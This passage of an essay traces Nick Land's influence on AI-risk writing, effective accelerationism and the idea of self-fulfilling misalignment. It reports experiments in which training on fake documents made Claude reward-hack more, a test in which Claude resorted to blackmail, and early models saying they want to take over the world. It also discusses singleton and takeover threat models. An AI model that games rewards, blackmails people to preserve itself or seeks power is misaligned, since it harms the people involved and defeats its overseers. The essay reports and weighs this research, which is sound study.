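Like Land, Alexander believes that unrestrained competition will eliminate whatever does not help anyone compete, including human values. He also borrows the name Gnon, using it alongside Moloch for what he calls the current rulers of the universe. The podcast Very Bad Wizards wondered whether he was "a little too friendly" to Land's outlook. But Alexander refuses to submit to Gnon and Moloch because, he wrote, they "want us dead, and with us everything we value". He would rather defeat them and take their place. On his account, submitting would gain people little anyway, because the competition would continue until they had nothing left to give up.

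Alexander's plan depends on what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent without rivals. If the first superintelligence cared about human values, it could act as a "Gardener" over the whole universe and end races to the bottom. If it cared about something else, Moloch, Alexander's name for the forces behind those races, would have won for good. On this view, choosing a machine's goals is the most important decision anyone will ever make, whereas Land thought the choice would make no difference in the end.

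An authority that fined polluters $300 a month would be enough to protect the lake, since a farmer gains only $299 by polluting. Alexander goes further and calls for a ruler of the universe because authorities compete too, and only something with no rivals would escape the problem. Countries arm because their neighbours do, and a country with strict rules can lose business to one without them.

The Gardener's central control is also what makes it frightening. Alexander admitted that such control means "you risk Stalin", and Carlsmith thinks he ended up accepting a substantial part of that risk. Carlsmith also points out that the Gardener wants to control everything, which is the usual complaint against a paperclip maximizer. They differ only in what they would do with the power. He doubts that competition is quite so hostile to goodness, and considers it an open question how well superintelligences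 might cooperate without a ruler.

Land's defence of Social Darwinism, which lumpenspace later placed first in the compendium on LessWrong, amounts to an answer to Alexander, though it deals with selection in general. In Land's view, a cruel process of selection produced everything good, including the people who now want to stop it, so a gardener who ended the process would prevent anything better from appearing. Land may be right about where good things came from, but that does not oblige people to keep the process going.

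### Machines trading with machines

Alexander returned to the subject in his 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* He opened by calling the post "inspired by" Land, explaining that he didn't want to credit Land fully in case he had misunderstood him. This acknowledgement is one of the clearest pieces of evidence that Land influenced a leading writer on AI risk.

The post begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the supply chain a mother wants to drive her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, then the workers, then the chief executive with software and robots, and each replacement raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries end up in trucks that carry raw materials between other automated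 companies. Such an economy could grow for centuries and spread to other planets without benefiting anyone.

Alexander spent much of the post doubting this scenario. He argued that the first companies must sell to human beings, the next can sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers ought to end in a person. The same goes for shareholders. Two automated firms, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using mining robots to get steel, could in principle trade with each other forever, but nobody has a reason to set them up, so it would have to happen by accident. He mentioned two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million.

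Alexander was more worried about control. Governments already struggle to stop companies from finding loopholes, and a superintelligent company would find more. Regulating business would become the problem of making AI friendly, which nobody had solved. But he expected a superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could develop.

One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum follows Land further than Alexander did. It uses his name Pythia for the end result of the process and describes markets as an optimizing system with no fundamental need to run on humans. It repeats Land's selection argument with power in place of intelligence, and predicts the same contest among the parts of a single mind. The essay equates the outcome with the death of everyone on Earth, and so argues that alignment has to prevent it. It suggests that a well-designed superintelligence might resist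 by checking itself for drift and restoring earlier copies. It also claims that Pythia will emerge from any flaw in an alignment plan, which is a strong claim, since most real systems tolerate some error.

### Buyers, workers and laws

The strongest practical objection to Land is that capitalism still needs people. The first commenter on Alexander's post said that managers and investors might be replaceable but consumers were not, because there were seven billion of them. Companies also need employees, as well as courts to enforce their contracts.

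Cheap and capable AI labour would remove the need for workers most directly, with effects beyond wages. Alexander had been puzzled that kindness and art, which he personified as a god called Elua, had survived competition. A LessWrong reader suggested that human productivity depends on them, so competition, Alexander's Moloch, would not eliminate them until machines could do the work. If so, capitalism's long record of making people richer is weak evidence about how they would fare once it no longer depended on their work.

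Human buyers would last longer, but they could lose most of their influence even as they got richer. Suppose their spending makes up half of an economy and grows by 2% a year, while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 50 years, they buy about 2.7 times as much as before, but their share of all spending has fallen to just over 1%. Firms would then have little reason to care what people wanted. People who owned enough of the automated companies could avoid this, since they would have the profits to spend.

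In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that the law, the remaining safeguard, may not be enough. Governments, cultures and companies have served people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if no AI rebels or seizes power. People also cannot easily use one institution to correct another, because wealth made by machines can buy political influence and shape opinion.

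Kulveit and colleagues' argument closely resembles Land's but doesn't depend on his philosophy, so it is better described as a parallel than as a case of his influence. Land sees government as the main brake on capital, while they expect governments to be drawn into the same process. For now, governments can still act as a brake, because an automated company needs sites for its data centres and a connection to the electricity grid, and a government can refuse it both.

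## What "accelerationism" and "hyperstition" came to mean in the tech industry and AI research

Two words associated with Land have spread much further than his arguments. "Accelerationism", which Noys coined and Land adopted, became a slogan for technology investors who expect machines to make everyone richer. "Hyperstition", which comes from Land's circle at Warwick in the 1990s, is now used in debates about how to train language models.

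"Accelerationism" also has a violent meaning that has little to do with AI. In 2024, the head of Australia's security agency warned about "accelerationists", meaning neo-Nazis and others on the far right who want to bring society down (Lê 2026, *The no-human future*).

### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022, a Twitter user using the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. The name is a dig at effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long worried about AI. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Verdon admits that the announcement was partly a joke, but e/acc later attracted Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

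The founders explained their thinking that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to take in and use up energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe favours whatever captures more energy, and that it therefore produced life, then intelligence, then large organisations such as companies. They call capitalism "a form of intelligence" because it keeps moving resources to wherever they help civilisation grow. They conclude that people should speed this process up instead of trying to steer it, and they call its limit the "technocapital singularity".

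That phrase comes from the opening of "Meltdown", though the founders don't mention this. They name Land only in a footnote, where they credit him with also emphasising capitalism as a form of intelligence in his "original founding text for accelerationism". In a 2026 podcast interview, the physicist Steve Hsu called the idea that the universe drifts towards greater intelligence a "Nick Landian" perspective. Verdon did not address the comparison and replied with a point about genes. He described e/acc as a framework that its founders had built from physics.

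The founders' case against regulation relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population improves at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much its members differ. If half the firms in an industry don't grow and the other half grow by 20% a year, average growth starts at 10%. After a year the faster firms make up more of the industry, and the average has risen to about 10.9%. If half the firms instead shrink by 20% and half grow by 40%, the average rises from 10% to about 18.2%. The variance is nine times as large, and so is the improvement. A regulator who makes firms more alike will therefore slow the improvement.

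The arithmetic assumes that a firm which fails harms only itself. If one laboratory's mistake could kill everybody, greater variety would also make that mistake more likely, and there would be no survivors to improve the average. Hsu made a similar point to Verdon, saying that people who fear AI would accept plenty of variety as long as the risk of disaster for humans stayed low. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because breakthroughs come from the extreme outcomes. Sometimes they do, but companies still discover cures even though medical regulators keep many poisons off the market.

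Fitness also measures only how fast something multiplies, which may not benefit anyone. The founders say they follow the "will of the universe". A reader replied below the post with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body for younger living things. The reply is fair, and it applies equally to the neoreactionaries who wanted everyone to submit to Gnon.

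### Abundance or replacement

Land does not promise that people will benefit from acceleration. In his introduction to the subject, he describes mankind as capital's "temporary host, not its master".

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) credits Land for the phrase "techno-capital machine" but gives it nearly the opposite meaning. Andreessen writes that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that it "works for us". He thinks more technology can solve any problem. He also names Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, as The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* notes, but the list includes several dozen people.

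Andreessen has the stronger argument about the past, but Land's prediction is about a time when the machine no longer needs people. Andreessen needs some reason to think people will still control the machine if he is to be confident that it will go on serving them.

E/acc's founding notes are closer to Land than the manifesto is. The founders say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't care whether minds run on brains or chips. They think intelligence must leave the human body to reach the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. Lê writes that effective accelerationists expect techno-capitalism only to improve our lives, which describes Andreessen well but not these notes.

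Unlike Land, the founders want whatever replaces us to be conscious. They say we need not worry about intelligent "zombies", machines with no inner experience, because conscious minds would out-compete them. They offer no evidence for this. If consciousness uses energy without making a machine better at its work, then by their own principle the zombies would out-compete conscious minds.

More recently, Verdon told Hsu that he expects genetically altered people, human-machine hybrids and purely artificial minds, and that he is at peace with all of them. He thinks people who refuse to change will fade out, hence his motto "accelerate or die". But he is frightened of any single government or company controlling the most powerful AI, and wants open-source models to spread that power. The Gardener that Alexander hoped for is close to what Verdon fears. Verdon also says that nobody can stop progress,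 but warns that a world government might. If one could, physics does not guarantee progress, and he also needs a political argument for acceleration.

Other supporters sound nothing like Land. Tan described himself on Twitter as a moderate Democrat and said that e/acc cared about "creating as much human abundance as possible". Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by a blogger from an earlier generation of accelerationists, treats this as a very funny admission that e/acc is "a centrist accelerationism". The founders have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. One of them, known as Bayeslord, called this work "reliability engineering".

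Land may not object to any of this. In conversation with Lê, he discussed communists who want to speed up capitalism because they think it will eventually abolish work. Land doubts it will lead where they hope, but said that if they recommend acceleration, "then I'm your brother". By that standard, he could also welcome Andreessen.

### Libertarianism under a new name

Critics have suggested that e/acc only adds some philosophy to what the technology industry already believed. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's "same old impulses". Even Turing Church's sympathetic essay *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* acknowledges that e/acc has a "radically libertarian slant", which its author likes.

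The critics are mostly right about policy. E/acc supports free markets, light regulation and competition, and it distrusts central planning, as libertarians have long done. Verdon told Hsu that he was happy with the Trump administration's AI policy because it leaned "towards libertarian and deregulation". The founders' reasons are more unusual. Most libertarians defend markets because people have rights or will be better off, whereas the thermodynamic argument in the founding notes depends on neither and would still hold if there were no people left.

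Probably few supporters joined for those reasons. The New Atlantis attributes e/acc's popularity to a mood in the industry. Public opinion had turned against technology companies after 2016, some of their own engineers had begun to warn about AI, and e/acc's message was that people could be proud of building things again. According to the magazine, the technologists who turned to Land and Yarvin belonged to a different faction, which blamed America's troubles on its managerial class and grew into the New Right.

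### What Land says about his influence

In 2025 the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson's audience that Land received messages from demons and that his ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". That October Andreessen's firm discussed Land on its own podcast, in *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025). The episode notes call him "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher". The episode's full title ends "Who Is Nick Land?", so the firm evidently didn't assume that its listeners knew who he was.

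About a week after Flynn's appearance, a writer for the magazine Compact asked Land whether he really had so much influence. Land said he had "no idea" and was not in regular contact with anyone in the industry. He then said that Flynn and Carlson had the direction of influence wrong. They thought a wild idea of his had passed into Silicon Valley, but in his view "that stuff is coming back to us" from the future. This makes his influence impossible to test, because even if engineers haven't read him, he can say the ideas reached them from the future by another route.

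Land was more modest about politics. Something like the neoreactionary coalition was now close to power in Washington, but it had got there through elections, which he had dismissed. He called this "a shock" and said he couldn't pretend it vindicated him as a prophet.

VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* gives a first-hand account of the San Francisco party in February 2026. Wolf Tivy, the founder of Palladium magazine, hosted it, and his invitation promised a "Nick Land Acknowledgement". The guests included the musician Grimes and a co-founder of the iris-scanning cryptocurrency Worldcoin. Land answered questions for about an hour on subjects such as Gnostic Calvinism and whether we live in a simulation. When someone later asked what had become of the Dark Enlightenment, Land said it would be "absolutely fantastic" to see the world break up into tiny states, but that nobody expected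 this soon. The VICE reporter writes that Land's ideas have begun to influence the policies of the most powerful people on Earth, but names none of these policies. The party is good evidence of Land's fame among people who work in technology, but only weak evidence that he has changed what they do.

### Hyperstition before language models

Land has long told a story about ideas arriving from the future. The CCRU, the group he helped run at Warwick, defined hyperstition as an "element of effective culture that makes itself real" and as a fiction that works as a "time-traveling device".

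The first part of this definition is familiar. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The second part is peculiar to Land and his friends. In their version, the fiction comes true because it was a signal from the future, as if the bank's collapse had caused the rumour. People who use "hyperstition" about AI have generally kept only the first part.

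Verdon often uses the term "hyperstition". He told Hsu that "we tend to hyperstition the outcomes we think about", and that people obsessed with AI doom therefore make it more likely. He had several mechanisms in mind. For example, researchers who study dangerous viruses may create one and let it escape, and people who threaten to bomb data centres may give machines a reason to fight back. Both are possible, but neither supports his advice to stop thinking about the danger. Aircraft engineers think about crashes all the time, and flying is safer because they do. Verdon doesn't follow the advice himself. When Hsu asked him to describe the future he feared most, he said he didn't want to give anyone ideas, and then described in some detail a world government with a mind-controlling AI.

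### When the prophecy is training data

AI researchers have a more specific mechanism in mind. Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, including many stories and essays about machines that betray their makers. In post-training, the company rewards the behaviour it wants, such as honest and helpful answers. A model that has learned to continue those stories and essays might act like the machines in them when it has to play the part of an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that an AI's behaviour or goals differ from what its makers intended.

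Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in 2025 with fake articles and blog posts about the company's model, Claude. One set described Claude as constantly "reward hacking", or cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task, while the other said it never did this. The researchers trained a version of Claude on each set, then gave both versions a difficult task on which cheating was tempting. The version trained on the first set cheated more often.

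This result mattered to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because critics had said that its scenarios of AI takeover might help cause a takeover. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group accepts the experiment but doubts that the effect matters much in practice. Hu and colleagues added their documents in a concentrated dose after pretraining, which has more effect than the same text scattered across the internet. Even simple post-training on Claude's behaviour then removed most of the cheating, though a slight excess remained in one version of the test. The group also says that Claude behaves much more like the assistant Anthropic wanted than like the Terminator.

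Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the pretraining stage directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

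This result is evidence against the AI Futures Project's view that post-training will overwhelm whatever a model learned earlier. The strength of that evidence is uncertain, because the models were small, the tests were simple, and leading companies do far more post-training. The experiment does not contradict the group's other expectation, that training on hard problems would become more important and would teach AIs to seek power whether or not they had ever seen a story about a robot uprising.

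The study supports the AI Futures Project on a more practical question, whether people should stop writing about dangerous AI. The group had argued that companies could filter their training data, and that if bad examples make an AI worse, good ones should make it better. Tice and colleagues tried both. Removing almost all discussion of AI from the training text helped a little, and adding good examples helped far more. Companies can therefore reduce the problem without asking people to stop writing about dangerous AI.

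### The dispute over Anthropic's emphasis

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the idea to a larger audience in January 2026. In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he called the conviction that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He also worried that science fiction about rebellious machines might affect how real ones behave. Only the second remark is clearly about training data. One LessWrong reader pointed out that the first could be about people, because if everyone who fears AI refuses to work on it, the least careful people will build it.

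In May 2026 a post on LessWrong accused Anthropic of making too much of the idea. The company had been investigating why Claude resorted to blackmail in an artificial test, and on Twitter it traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Many large accounts shared this as proof that people who write about dangerous AI cause it, which Anthropic had not said. The post complained that the company did not correct them, and argued that Anthropic would be to blame in any case if it knowingly trained an AI on such text and the AI turned out to be dangerous.

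Anthropic's researchers had considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded the blackmail, or whether it came from pretraining and post-training had failed to suppress it. They decided that the second was largely responsible. Training Claude on stories about admirable AIs had made it behave better, and the improvement survived later training, so pretraining could plausibly have a lasting effect too. But the best remedy was to have Claude reason through ethical dilemmas, which has little to do with stories about AI. Several commenters defended the company on this point, saying that a remedy can work without revealing the cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that aren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

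The evidence suggests that the blackmail began in pretraining, but it does not show that stories about evil AI were responsible. A model could also have learned it from stories about human blackmailers, such as an angry employee, which are common online. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic gave a better example of a model learning from writing about AI in February 2026. They reported that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make more paperclips. It is hard to see where a model would get that ambition except from people discussing Bostrom's thought experiment.

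Anthropic did not use Land's word "hyperstition" in the Twitter thread or the blog post it linked to. One commenter searched both and did not find it, and the post's author agreed that the term was not the company's. Amodei and the AI Futures Project write of self-fulfilling beliefs and prophecies. Tice and colleagues write of self-fulfilling misalignment, though one of them treated "hyperstition" as a synonym when he joined the discussion. The experiments assume only that language models imitate their training text, an observation that does not depend on Land's work.

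The post accepted leaving stories about psychotic computers out of the training data, but argued that this would do little to reduce the risk from a superintelligence. It could work out the Omohundro drives without reading about them in fiction, or learn about seizing power from the Spanish conquest of the Americas.
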